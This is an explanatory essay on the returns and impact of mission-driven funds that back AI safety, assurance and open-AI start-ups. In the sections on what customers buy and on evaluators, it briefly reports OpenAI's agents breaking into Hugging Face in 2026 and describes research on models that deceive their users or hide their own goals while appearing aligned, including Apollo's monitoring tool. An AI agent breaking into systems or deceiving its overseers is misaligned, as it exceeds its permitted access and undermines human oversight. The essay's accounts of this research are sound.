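A low return may be fair if the investment is less risky. Finance researchers use beta to measure how strongly an investment moves with the stock market. A fund with a beta of 2 tends to gain or lose twice as much as the market, so its investors should expect a higher return. Suppose safe bonds pay 2% and shares average 10%, or 8 points more. A venture fund with a beta of 2 should then earn 18% (2 + 2 × 8), while an impact fund with a beta of 1.4 should earn 13.2% (2 + 1.4 × 8). The impact fund's investors would earn 4.8 points less, but they would give up nothing after adjusting for risk.

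In *The Risk and Return of Impact Investing Funds* (2022, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2024), Jeffers, Lyu and Posenau tested whether this happens in practice. They collected the dated payments, up to 2017, into and out of 94 impact funds that started between 1999 and 2015 and aimed for market returns. They compared these funds with American venture funds, and with private funds matched individually by type, starting year and size.

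Their simpler measure compares a fund's returns with what investors would have earned by putting the same money into the stock market on the same dates. It assumes a beta of 1, so it overstates the performance of high-beta funds when share prices are rising. To correct for this, Jeffers and colleagues multiplied each payment by exp(ah − br), where h is the time since the fund's first payment and r is the logarithm of the market's growth over that time. The simpler measure sets a to 0 and b to 1. Jeffers and colleagues instead estimated the values at which investments in the stock market and in safe government bills would both show no excess gain, which were a = 0.195 and b = 3.913. With these values, a payout that follows a large market rise counts for much less than it does under the simpler measure.

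| Average gain or loss per dollar committed | Impact funds | Venture funds | Matched funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the stock market, assuming a beta of 1 | −$0.20 | −$0.13 | −$0.03 |
| After adjusting for market risk | −$0.45 | −$0.44 | −$0.31 |

All three groups did badly compared with the stock market, but after the adjustment impact funds did no worse than venture funds. The matched funds look better by $0.14, though the difference was not statistically significant in direct tests. When Jeffers and colleagues weighted the funds by size, impact funds did slightly better than both other groups. Impact funds had a beta above 1 but clearly below the venture funds' beta of about 2.

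With only 94 funds, the study could easily miss a modest gap. About half of the funds volunteered their own accounts, and these had higher IRRs than the rest, although their multiples were similar. Many funds were still running in 2017, so their final values are managers' estimates.

The two studies differ partly because Jeffers and colleagues left out funds that openly offered below-market returns, while Barber and colleagues included them. Barber and colleagues also lacked the dated payments needed to estimate beta, which measures how much a fund's returns move with the stock market. They argued that risk didn't explain the gap, because returns varied about as much among impact funds as among ordinary ones after 2000. But beta captures only part of that variation. Both results could be right if impact investors earned less and took less market risk.

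A foundation that pays for grants out of its returns may care most about the size of those returns, while a pension fund that already owns many shares has more reason to value a lower beta. Adjusting for risk probably helps AI funds less than other impact funds. Prices of AI start-ups depend on much the same hopes as prices of listed technology companies, so an AI fund's beta could easily be as high as an ordinary venture fund's.

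### Newer figures and older cases

*2025 Impact Investing Update* (Wiek and Villegas, 2025) uses PitchBook's database of about 5,000 impact funds of all types. The median impact fund had a higher IRR than the median ordinary fund in only two starting years since 2006. But impact funds invest far more in infrastructure and other physical assets, which have had the lowest returns of any private strategy over the past decade. When Wiek and Villegas compared each fund with others of the same strategy, region and period, the medians for impact and ordinary funds that started from 2005 onwards were very similar.

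The top impact funds beat their benchmarks by less than the top ordinary funds did, and the bottom impact funds fell further behind than the bottom ordinary funds. This should worry a limited partner who invests in venture capital for the chance of an exceptional fund. Wiek and Villegas couldn't separate funds that intended to earn less from funds that earned less without intending to.

An older survey had more favorable results. ThinkAdvisor's *Impact Investing Returns as Good as S&P 500* (2015) reports that Wharton School researchers surveyed 53 impact funds and found that, before fees, those seeking market returns kept pace with the American stock market. Successful managers may have been more willing to respond.

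The International Finance Corporation, the part of the World Bank that invests in private companies in developing countries, has the strongest long record. In *Long-run Returns to Private Equity in Emerging Markets*, Cole, Melecky and colleagues (2020) found that its risk-adjusted returns were comparable to the American stock market's from 1961 to at least 2010. Returns fell as local banking systems developed and countries relaxed their controls on foreign money. An investor with a public purpose can apparently do well where money is scarce, but loses that advantage as other investors arrive. AI as a whole has plenty of money, so only its less fashionable areas offer that advantage.

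American community development funds try to bring venture capital to places and businesses that usually go without it. In a study of 28 of these funds, cited by Barber and colleagues, Kovner and Lerner found that the funds tended to back younger companies in industries venture investors usually avoid, and had fewer successful exits. A company that tests AI models for dangers nobody pays to prevent could also struggle to find a buyer, even though AI assurance is a much more fashionable industry.

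Clean energy is a closer technical comparison. Kerr and colleagues described how venture investors retreated from biofuels and solar power because proving that a plant worked took so much time and money. Software that checks a model for security flaws is relatively cheap to try, but training an open rival to the frontier labs' models is more like building the biofuel plant, because the investor must spend heavily before learning whether it works.

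Small investments also raise a fund's costs. Miller Center's *True Cost of Impact First Investing* (2026) compared funds that put impact ahead of profit with similar ordinary funds. The impact-first funds in its sample completed more deals a year and spent less on each one, but they spent more per dollar invested because each deal was small and needed a lot of attention. Some of the lost return may therefore reflect the cost of careful work with small companies rather than poor choices.

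### What changed at the companies

Most research on impact funds measures returns rather than results for the public. *Impact Investing and Worker Outcomes* (Lerner, Lithell and Phillips, 2025) is an exception that uses confidential American census records to follow companies backed by impact investors. It matches each company with up to five similar ones that had ordinary venture funding and up to five that had none.

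The impact-backed companies were more often in areas with more poor, unemployed and Black residents. They were also more likely than venture-backed companies in those areas to have Black or Hispanic founders. After the investment, they hired more women, minorities and people with less education. They grew faster than the companies with no venture funding, but generally lagged behind venture-backed ones in jobs and total pay. Average earnings followed the same pattern over the next four years, although Black, Hispanic and lower-ranking workers did relatively better at impact-backed companies.

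These results make it hard to argue that impact funds merely relabel ordinary investments. But Lerner and colleagues don't claim that the funds' money caused the changes. The funds may have picked companies that already planned to hire this way and would have done so with money from other investors.

### When does an investment make a difference?

Brest and Born, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2013, define an impact investor as someone who seeks social benefits that would not happen without the investment. This requirement, called additionality, is difficult to meet. Suppose an AI security company will bring the public $20 million of benefit, and a mission-aligned fund invests $5 million just before an ordinary investor would have offered the same terms. The company does what it would have done anyway, so the fund has added nothing. If another company will bring only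 $4 million of benefit but nobody else will fund it, investing there adds the full $4 million.

A fund can rarely be sure whether another investor would have stepped in. If the chance of that is p, the fund's investment adds an expected (1 − p) times the benefit. If p is 90%, investing in the popular company adds $2 million, half as much as investing in the neglected one. At 80%, the two investments add the same amount. This calculation leaves out what the displaced investor does with the money, which could go to another safety company or to a careless one.

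High returns make additionality less likely, because they attract other investors. The three foundations that bought shares in Anthropic in 2024 probably changed little at the company, since so many others wanted to invest. Brest and Born accept that an investor with special knowledge of a small private market could earn a market return and still make a difference, but they doubt that much impact investing fits this description. In a passage quoted by ImpactAlpha, the new edition of *Money Well Spent*, a book on philanthropy that Brest co-wrote, advises taking claims of private information "with a grain of salt", because ordinary private investors compete hard for such information too. AI funds make this kind of claim when they cite their contacts among safety researchers.

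Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, model what happens when investors compete to own socially valuable companies. They find strategies that do more good than the most common approaches and also earn higher returns. Competition can explain both advantages. When socially minded investors all want the same company, they push up its price and crowd out people who would have funded it anyway. They could pay less and do more good by backing useful companies that attract fewer such investors.

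Green and Roth also conclude that raising a company's profitability can do more good than raising its social value directly. A more profitable company can attract ordinary investors, which frees socially minded ones to fund something else. For an AI fund, this could mean helping an auditing company find paying customers before asking it to publish more of its work for free.

In *A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment*, Oehmke and Opp (2024) argue that a responsible fund can reduce the harm a company does even when the company can get all the money it wants from profit-seeking investors. To do this, the fund's rules must let it accept a lower return in exchange, and it must judge each deal against what the company would do without the fund's investment.

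Suppose a developer can release a model quickly, earn $10 million and cause $6 million of harm to the public. It could instead release the model carefully, earn $8 million and cause no harm. Ordinary investors will finance the quick release. A fund that accepts $2 million less can make the careful release equally attractive to the developer, and the public avoids $6 million of harm. A fund that must earn a market return can't make this offer. A fund that only refuses to own careless companies also changes nothing in this case, because the developer takes someone else's money.

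The result is different when companies are short of money. Oehmke and Opp find that a responsible fund then does the most good by helping cleaner producers grow, and that society gains more when profit-seeking investors also take part. A small assurance company that needs more money than any mission-aligned fund can provide would fit this case.

A fund that accepts lower returns also needs to show that its investments did more good than the forgone money would have done as grants. The shortfall of $10 million to $18 million on a $50 million fund would pay for roughly 65 to 120 grants of $150,000, the top of the usual range at EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund.

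### What carries over to AI funds

None of these studies reports returns for AI mission funds as a group. PitchBook's 17 categories of impact funds include energy, health and waste, but not AI. The 4.7-point gap is a poor forecast for a fund like Juniper's because only 6% of the impact funds in that study focused on information technology, compared with 45% of the ordinary ones, and 23% focused on Africa, compared with 2%. Adjusting for region and industry cut the estimated gap roughly in half, and there is no reason to expect that part of the loss at an American software fund.

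An AI fund could also do worse than the older funds. The two main studies include no fund started after 2015, so they miss most of the AI boom. A rule against investing in frontier labs would probably have cost a fund more than most of the older funds' missions did.

AI funds will also find it harder to show what their investors achieved by accepting lower returns. Lerner and colleagues could measure jobs and wages, but nobody can directly count the accidents an audit prevented.

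The evidence about investors probably carries over better, because a pension fund has the same legal duties whatever it invests in. The fund's purpose still matters, though. Barber and colleagues found that investors gave up 3.0 to 4.7 percentage points of return a year for funds focused on the environment, poverty, or women and minorities, but nothing measurable for funds focused on services such as health and education. The samples are small, but Barber and colleagues suggest that investors accept lower returns for benefits that look like public goods, and not for those a business could sell at a profit. If so, a fund for safety tests that nobody will buy has a better case for concessionary capital than a fund for security software that already sells.

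## Can auditing and safety tools earn venture returns?

Large venture firms now pay high prices for shares in AI assurance companies, but there is little sign yet of cash reaching the specialist funds that invested early. The case that it will rests largely on a comparison with cybersecurity. Ralston credits cybersecurity with making the internet economy possible and notes that it is now a $300 billion industry. He likewise expects businesses to hesitate to use AI until someone can show them that it's safe, and to pay whoever can. He thinks safety companies have to become profitable because charity and regulation can't spread safety widely enough on their own.

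Most of the evidence for this hesitation comes from companies that sell products to address it. DNV's *Shaping the future of AI assurance* claims that 95% of industrial AI pilot projects fail because nobody can trust them to scale safely. It gives no source for the figure, and pilots also fail for other reasons, such as cost. In Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed to Help Enterprises Deploy AI* (2025), the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, similarly describes businesses that feel pressure to use AI but don't know which tools to trust or who will be responsible if something goes wrong.

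Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that customers of the software platform GitHub were wary of its AI coding tool, Copilot, because of legal risks over intellectual property. Nat Friedman, GitHub's former chief executive, then spent a couple of years looking for an AI insurance start-up, and decided to invest in AIUC after a 90-minute meeting. This account comes from AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, but Friedman did invest.

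Ralston concedes that profit alone is unlikely to solve the gravest dangers, including misaligned AI, authoritarian rule made permanent by mass surveillance, and a society that can no longer agree on what is real. He writes that all three demand public investment, international cooperation and sustained research, which implies that SAIF could succeed completely and still leave them mostly unsolved.

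### Four specialist funds

SAIF, Juniper Ventures, Halcyon Ventures and Lionheart Ventures invest in this area, though Lionheart also invests heavily in health. Ralston offers the founders SAIF backs weekly office hours and coaching for their Y Combinator applications. According to Superscout's investor directory entry, *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)*, the fund has more than 25 portfolio companies and refuses to back fully autonomous weapons. McKay reported that when SAIF launched, Ralston declined to disclose its size, backers or planned number of investments.

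Juniper makes larger investments, typically $500,000 and ranging from $100,000 to $1.5 million, according to NFX's *Nick Fitz*, a profile of one of Juniper's founders. Superscout lists 12 companies for Juniper. DNV announced its commitment to Juniper's second fund but did not give the fund's total size.

Halcyon Ventures works alongside a nonprofit, Halcyon Futures. Its founder, Mike McCormick, came from an ordinary venture firm and set up the nonprofit before the fund, which The Delphi Podcast describes as flipping the usual model. Granted AI, a grants directory, counts 13 or more companies in the fund's portfolio. One of the few deals with a published figure is a €3.6 million pre-seed round in January 2026 for Asymmetric Security, a British company (Tech.eu, 2026). That figure covers the whole round, not just Halcyon's share.

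Lionheart aims to combine a better future for humanity with "attractive returns", according to *Lionheart Ventures*, a page from St Anne's College, Oxford, where Lionheart's founder studied. PipeSeed's *Lionheart Ventures* lists more than 34 companies and two exits but doesn't name the exits. It also lists a strong focus on health care, wellness and biotechnology, so the exits may be unrelated to AI.

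| Fund | Typical first cheque | Stage | Companies | Fund size | Exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAIF | $100,000 | Pre-seed, seed | Over 25 | Undisclosed | None listed |
| Juniper | $500,000 | Pre-seed, seed | 12 | Not stated | None listed |
| Halcyon | Not stated | Early | 13 or more | Not stated | None listed |
| Lionheart | Not stated | Mostly seed | Over 34 | Not stated | 2, unnamed |

Most of these figures come from directories, which can be out of date, but they suggest that the funds are small. Twenty-five first cheques from SAIF add up to $2.5 million, and twelve typical cheques from Juniper add up to $6 million, although either fund may have put more into later rounds.

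Small successes can be enough for a small fund, but SAIF's stakes are also small. After three typical funding rounds it owns 0.59% of a company, so that company would have to sell for $424 million to pay back all 25 cheques, or $1.27 billion to triple the money.

The funds have also invested in many of the same companies. An online profile of Halcyon's founder, Mike McCormick, lists Goodfire, Gray Swan, Softmax, Lucid Computing, Haize Labs and Musubi, although the list mixes the fund's holdings with his earlier investments. Juniper has invested in all six. It also shares Lucid Computing, AIUC and Apollo Research with SAIF. In total, SAIF or Halcyon's founder has backed eight of Juniper's twelve companies. A foundation that invested in all of these funds to spread its risk would be much less diversified than the number of funds suggests.

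### Goodfire's gains on paper

Goodfire has raised $207 million in three rounds. It announced the first, a $7 million seed round, in August 2024. Lightspeed, a large venture firm, led that round, and Juniper was among the smaller investors. Menlo Ventures, another large firm, led the $50 million Series A, which Goodfire described in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. B Capital led the $150 million Series B in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

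Juniper's stake isn't public, so this is a rough estimate of what an early investment might be worth. Suppose Juniper invested its typical $500,000, and the seed investors together bought 18% of Goodfire, the median in Walker's data. Juniper would have owned 1.29%. If the Series A investors also took 18%, and the Series B investors 12% ($150 million of $1.25 billion, assuming the valuation includes the new money), Juniper would now own 0.93%. At the Series B price, that stake would be worth $11.6 million, or 23 times the investment. This one success could cover the cost of a portfolio of twelve typical Juniper investments nearly twice over.

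All of that gain is on paper, and a lower sale price would hurt an early investor more than its ownership percentage suggests. Suppose another company bought Goodfire for $300 million, and the Series A and B investors held preferred shares that entitled them to get their $200 million back first. Juniper would get 1.29% of the remaining $100 million, or about $1.3 million. Its return would fall from 23 times its money to 2.6 times, even though $300 million is a large price for a company that was only about two years old at its Series B.

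Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute (a biology research organisation) as partners, and offers its platform to a few other organisations. Its funding announcements contain no revenue figures.

Goodfire probably would have got its start without Juniper, because Lightspeed and Menlo invested in the same seed round. Menlo even gave a reason that a mission-aligned fund could have given, arguing in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* that AI models will soon be everywhere and that people won't be comfortable letting "black boxes" govern their lives. Juniper invested again in the Series B, according to Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation to Design Models* (2026), but B Capital led that round, and the lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms.

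### Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company

Apollo Research, by contrast, relied on charity to pay for its early work. It launched in 2023 as a legal part of an existing nonprofit, and its backers included a large philanthropic funder (Open Philanthropy, *Apollo Research*). Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. It argued that demand for its research and testing was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet. The new company bought the intellectual property it wanted from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside firm it had hired.

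The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, with Juniper, SAIF and several others taking part. Apollo did not disclose the amount or valuation, but it said the round was oversubscribed, which makes it hard for Juniper or SAIF to claim that Apollo needed their money. The earlier donors have a stronger claim because they funded Apollo's work before there was a company to invest in. Donors still support its governance and part of its research.

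AIUC sells a safety standard for AI agents together with audits against that standard and insurance for when an agent causes harm. Its founders have close ties to the AI safety field. Kvist was an early employee of Anthropic and sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder, was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. But an ordinary investor, Friedman's firm, supplied $10 million of the company's $15 million seed round, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025). Other named investors included the firms Emergence and Terrain, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann.

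Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* puts AIUC's value after that round at $57.4 million, so the new investors bought about 26% of the company. If SAIF had invested $100,000 on its standard terms just before the round, its shares would have been worth a little over $420,000 afterwards. In September, *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported that the company had raised $40 million, without giving a valuation, so outsiders can't tell how much an early stake has gained since.

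None of the four specialist funds led any of these rounds. They are more likely to have made a difference before the first round, when a researcher is deciding whether to start a company. Juniper's partners mentor AI safety researchers for one or two hours a week through a MATS fellowship, and one of the partners founded Seldon Labs. Halcyon's nonprofit looks for potential leaders and introduces them to co-founders. According to McCormick's profile on Founder Lodge, Halcyon has helped launch more than 20 organisations and companies and helped them raise over $300 million in further funding. Some of those founders might have found help elsewhere. The $300 million is also money that investors and donors have put in, so it is even weaker evidence of financial returns than a paper valuation.

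### When the customer is the company under test

Apollo Research earns money from some of the companies whose models it tests, which could make it reluctant to report bad results. It addresses this problem in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, and generally asks the companies it works for to pay market rates until the industry finds a better arrangement. It refuses fees that depend on a test's outcome, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's tests.

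These rules prevent the crudest conflicts, but a customer who dislikes a report can still hire someone else next time. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year, and both expect to renew the contract for four more years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing those renewals by 30 percentage points, the evaluator loses an expected $1.2 million in revenue, even though no fee depends on the result. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an evaluator that specialises in them can't easily replace a lost customer.

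Most people who rely on an audit can't check its quality. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the abilities of AI models as a "credence good", meaning that buyers have to take quality on trust. It notes that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when the developers they evaluate also pay them, and that a group of evaluators has proposed minimum conditions on fees, recusal and access to models. If buyers can't tell a strict audit from a lenient one, a lenient auditor can win customers from a strict one.

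Tests run honestly can also mislead. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers, and compared fully public tests with tests that kept some contents secret. Secrecy brought most test scores closer to how well the models served customers, but made a few less accurate. The researchers treat the simulation as a source of ideas to check, and it doesn't model bribery or pressure. Still, it suggests that an evaluator's independence doesn't guarantee that its tests measure what users need.

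Better testing may also make evaluators more dependent on their customers. Apollo Research argues, in posts summarised on *Our blog*, that testing a finished model is too late to catch some failures. It cites the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo traces the problem to a much earlier stage of development, and wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with the same access as employees. They would see much more, but the lab could end that access. Apollo also proposes public reports, which would make it harder for a lab to hide a bad result.

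Apollo's board also offers some protection. One of its three directors is a "mission director", who must be independent of both the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI. If the board grows to six, a second mission director will join. Either way, mission directors would hold a third of the votes, so the other directors could outvote them unless Apollo gives them further powers. Apollo says it is still working on additional safeguards.

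Outsiders can check its ban on investment from the labs only if they know who its investors are. SAIF owns part of Apollo, and Ralston declined to name SAIF's backers when the fund launched. There is no evidence that a frontier lab is among them, but publishing the list would settle the question, and a specialist fund that invests in auditors has an unusually good reason to publish it.

AIUC's conflict of interest is different because the same company writes the standard, arranges the audits and sells the insurance. AI companies pay for certification to win business customers, so AIUC has a reason to make its certificate achievable. Kvist compares the standard to SOC 2, a security certificate that software companies show to customers. Companies seeking SOC 2 choose and pay their own auditors, so the comparison doesn't resolve the conflict.

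Kvist replies that insurance gives the insurer a financial reason to be strict, because it loses money when a certified agent causes damage. He points to American car insurers, who built crash-test standards, and says the world needs independent bodies to do the same for AI agents. This is a good argument for the losses that the insurance covers. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million in losses and are backed by established insurers. According to Neely, AIUC's premise is that a $20 coding agent can do $200 million of damage. If that happened, an insurer that pays at most $50 million would have much less reason to worry about the other $150 million.

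### What customers buy

The companies that raise money most easily tend to protect businesses from their own AI systems or from hackers. Geordie AI, a London company, sells a platform for monitoring and governing companies' AI agents. Balderton Capital led its $30 million Series A, which valued the company at about $180 million including the new money (Kahn, 2026, *Geordie AI raises $30 million Series A to be ‘air traffic control’*). Its valuation before the new money was about $150 million, nearly twice PitchBook-NVCA's median of $83 million for American AI companies at the same stage. AIUC also has competition from Harbor, another San Francisco company, which has raised $10 million to address the risks of AI agents (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*).

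Investors disagree more about how soon AI security will become a large business than about how important it is. Sequoia Capital, which invested in the AI security company Irregular, reports that Irregular already earns millions in revenue, but calls the AI security market "nascent" outside large companies and those built around cloud computing. Revenue on that scale makes Irregular a real business, but it could not yet support the valuations that some assurance companies have reached.

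RunSybil is a clear example of a corporate security product. Its AI agent attacks a company's live software as a hacker would, so that the company can fix weaknesses before a real attacker finds them. Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI’s first security hire*, reports that it raised $40 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures. Its customers include software start-ups such as Cursor and Notion, and several large, unnamed financial institutions. The public gains something when a bank fixes its software, but a product like this doesn't reveal whether a frontier model is hiding its intentions from its developer.

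Apollo argues that the problems its customers have now will converge with the dangers of more capable systems. It is building Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents. Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* presents Watcher as part of its research on detecting models that pursue their own goals while appearing aligned. Apollo says it chooses problems whose solutions should still work on more capable systems. If that is right, a company that pays to stop an agent from damaging its code today is also funding tools that could catch a dangerous system later. The plan is plausible, because a coding agent that deceives its user is a small version of the failure Apollo worries about. But customers will mostly ask for features that solve immediate problems, and Apollo may have to turn down revenue to keep working on the larger danger.

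SAIF answers the same objection by pointing to the range of companies it backs. Ralston says these include companies that work on biological threats, fact-checking and data centre security, as well as ones that protect businesses. Lucid Computing, another of its companies, uses cryptography to prove where an AI system is running. A business might buy that to comply with data laws, and a government might use it to check whether another country is keeping an agreement about AI.

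Such a broad idea of safety makes it easier for a fund to find investments but harder for its limited partners to tell whether it is keeping to its purpose. In SAIF's launch statement, Ralston invites companies that build superhuman forecasting tools and better tools for negotiating trade deals and treaties. These tools could help governments avoid disasters, but they are also powerful AI products that ordinary venture investors would want to own.

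### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Good safety methods are often good engineering methods, as Goodfire's work on made-up answers has shown. Its Series B announcement describes a platform with two main uses. The first is training and adjusting models deliberately, so that developers can see what a model learns and intervene when it learns the wrong thing. The second is scientific discovery, such as finding new biological signs of Alzheimer's disease inside a model that another company had trained. Goodfire is also putting more effort into training methods, and invites organisations that want custom frontier models to become partners.

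Goodfire defends its work by arguing that developers now shape models mostly by trial and error, and that understanding models better would make them both safer and more useful. That is the right reason for a safety investor to fund this work. Removing a model's tendency to deceive people requires changing the model, and any tool that can do that can probably make other changes too.

The important question is whether the method does more to help people control AI than to speed up the arrival of AI they can't control. Nobody has measured either effect for Goodfire. A fund could at least ask its companies to publish methods that detect deception, and to think harder before publishing those that mainly make training cheaper. Apollo already does something similar with its research, starting each project at its highest level of secrecy and sharing more only when it judges that the benefits outweigh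 the risks.

Ralston wants AI to be both accelerated and aligned, so he has less reason to see a problem. DNV Ventures, one of Juniper's backers, likewise calls assurance essential to "unlocking AI's full potential".

### Investment from the frontier labs

Frontier labs now invest in companies that make safety tools. Anthropic and Menlo Ventures jointly run the Anthology Fund, which took part in RunSybil's $40 million round. Menlo describes Goodfire as one of the fund's first investments, and Anthropic also invested directly in Goodfire's Series A. The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026) reports that OpenAI has added a second venture fund to its OpenAI Startup Fund, with $400 million of its own money. That is 160 times DNV's $2.5 million commitment to Juniper's second fund, but the report does not indicate that OpenAI set it up for safety companies.

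Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company invested in Goodfire because people's ability to understand AI systems must keep pace with the systems' capabilities, and because Goodfire's field is among the best bets for achieving this. A lab also has expertise that few investors have, since it knows which safety problems its own engineers can't solve, and it could become a customer.

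A lab may prefer to fund safety companies whose tools make its models more reliable over those whose tools show the public how often the models fail. If labs supply a large share of the money for assurance, founders who want to raise it will build more reliability tools. A lab that owns shares in a start-up may also learn about its plans before the lab's rivals do. These concerns are based on labs' incentives rather than a known case of interference.

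How serious the risk is depends on what the company sells. Goodfire mostly sells tools that help developers build and understand models, so Anthropic's investment resembles an ordinary company's stake in a supplier. The same investment in Apollo would break Apollo's rules, because Apollo evaluates the labs and its judgments have to be credible. Mission-aligned funds could therefore be more useful to independent evaluators than to toolmakers, because an evaluator that turns down money from the labs needs investors who accept that policy. Apollo found such investors in SAIF and Juniper, but it had plenty of others.

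### When a larger company buys the start-up

Most successful start-ups sell themselves to another company, and AI security firms have begun to do so. In September 2026 the cybersecurity company Upwind bought Aegis, an Israeli AI security start-up. Beinsure's *Unicorn Upwind acquires Aegis and launches AI Labs for Cybersecurity* (2026) values the deal at tens of millions of dollars and reports that Upwind paid in its own shares. Upwind, valued at $3.8 billion in its last funding round, is also private, so most of Aegis's investors won't receive cash until Upwind goes public or is sold.

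Sales of this size do little for a fund that needs one enormous winner. If SAIF backed a company at its usual terms, and the company then raised one typical seed round and sold for $30 million, SAIF's stake would be 0.82%, worth $246,000. That is two and a half times the original cheque, but only a tenth of the $2.5 million SAIF invested in its 25 first cheques. Ten such sales out of 25 investments would be a remarkable record, but would return only about the $2.5 million invested.

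A sale can also end the independence that made an auditor valuable. If a frontier lab buys a company that tests its rivals' models, the rivals will probably stop handing over their models. If a cybersecurity firm buys it, the new owner may keep the parts that sell to businesses and drop research on dangers that no customer pays to prevent. Vinod Khosla, whose firm led RunSybil's round, thinks established security companies such as Palo Alto Networks may eventually enter RunSybil's market. They could build a competing product or buy a start-up that already has one.

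The new owner may also do some good, because a large security company can offer a safety tool to thousands of customers that a start-up would take years to reach. That reach may matter more than independence for a tool that protects businesses, but probably not for an evaluator of frontier models. A specialist fund that owns 1% can't stop such a sale, and it will have a strong financial reason to welcome it as the fund's partnership nears the end of its term.

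## What has venture money done for open and plural AI?

A company that builds open AI usually gives away the most valuable thing it makes, so it has to find something else to charge for, whereas an assurance company can sell a test, a certificate or an insurance policy.

### Hard to own, hard to sell

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download and run it. Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report found that open models handle roughly a third of AI use but earn only 4% of the revenue. On those figures, closed models earn about twelve times as much for the same amount of use. Competition probably explains much of the difference, because any cloud company can sell access to a model whose weights are public, and customers can pick the cheapest. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, citing the same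 report, says the cost of running open models fell between six- and fiftyfold in three years, which helps users but hurts anyone who hoped to charge a premium.

Smaller, task-specific systems are easier to own, but each has a small market. In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue for building more of them instead of one general chatbot. Their examples of specialised AI include AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, and FourCastNet, which predicts the weather. A tool for one profession or one language can be a sound business, but it will rarely grow large enough to cover the losses from a venture fund's failed investments.

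Companies that let users control their data lose one of the usual ways to keep customers, because users can take their data and leave. Lelapa AI, which builds language models in Africa, treats language data as the cultural property of the communities it came from. Its licence, inspired by Māori ideas about data sovereignty, gives those communities a share of the benefit. This is fairer to the communities, but Lelapa has less to sell to a future buyer than a company that owns its data outright.

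Decentralised computing and community governance raise the same difficulty. Flower AI makes open software for training a model on data held in many places, without moving the data to one data centre. Other people own the data and the computers. Flyte, the open workflow software behind the start-up Union.ai, is now a project of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software. This gives users more reason to trust Flyte, but Union.ai's competitors can use it too.

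Founders of such companies think openness can still protect a business. In Mozilla's *How founders are meeting the moment*, several argue that a community of users is harder to copy than secret code, though one warns that it takes "years of nurturing". Big companies mostly pay for duller things, such as login controls, permissions and audit logs. There may be a real market here. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. (Mozilla puts the sample at more than 950 developers, while Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, gives 1,494.)

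### Mozilla Ventures

Mozilla (2022) aimed its $35 million fund at companies between their seed and Series A rounds. The fund grew partly out of a trial programme for start-ups, which attracted hundreds of young founders with suitable ideas. Mozilla heard that these founders struggled to find investors who shared their aims.

Founders seeking investment from Mozilla's fund must first show a compelling product vision and a fit with the Mozilla Manifesto, a list of internet principles that includes privacy, openness and human dignity. Mozilla then looks at the team, the product and the business "just as other investors do". The fund also uses side letters, separate agreements signed alongside the main investment contract. Mozilla (2025) calls them a "lightweight tool" in its strategy for 2026 to 2028, so they probably bind founders less than a board seat or a veto would.

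Mozilla Ventures has made about 55 investments, according to its *(Human) agents of impact are shaping the algorithm for 'good AI'*. Even if it had spent its whole $35 million on them, the average would be only about $636,000 per investment. It now invests mostly at the pre-seed and seed stages, anywhere in the world.

Much of Mozilla's portfolio has little to do with plural AI. *Backing bold ideas*, by the fund's managing director, Nanabhay, lists Credo AI, Fiddler AI and Holistic AI, which help companies govern their AI systems, and Armilla AI, which offers AI insurance. All four would fit in an assurance fund. Early investments also included a password manager and an app that protects people from online harassment. In mid-2025 Mozilla counted "10+" open-source AI companies in a portfolio of roughly 50, including Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Other holdings with a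 clear claim to the label are Nous Research, which develops open models, and Probabl, which builds on scikit-learn, a widely used open library for machine learning.

The results so far are mostly funding rounds and product launches. Mozilla Ventures joined Fiddler's $30 million Series C, which RPS Ventures led. It also joined a $9 million seed round for Era, which makes software for AI gadgets; two other firms led that round. Pindo, a voice AI company, worked with a Rwandan bank on what Mozilla Ventures describes as the country's first voice banking agent in Kinyarwanda. Mozilla's strategy gives no IRR or multiple for the fund. Mozilla expects each fund to take 10 to 12 years, so a final result is unlikely before 2033.

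Fiddler and Era would probably have raised their money without Mozilla. Mozilla writes that the first three companies it backed "opened up space" for it among their shareholders, which suggests that it joined deals that didn't depend on it. Mozilla's money is more likely to have made a difference to Pindo, because a former Mozilla fellow founded the company and few venture firms compete to fund speech technology for East Africa.

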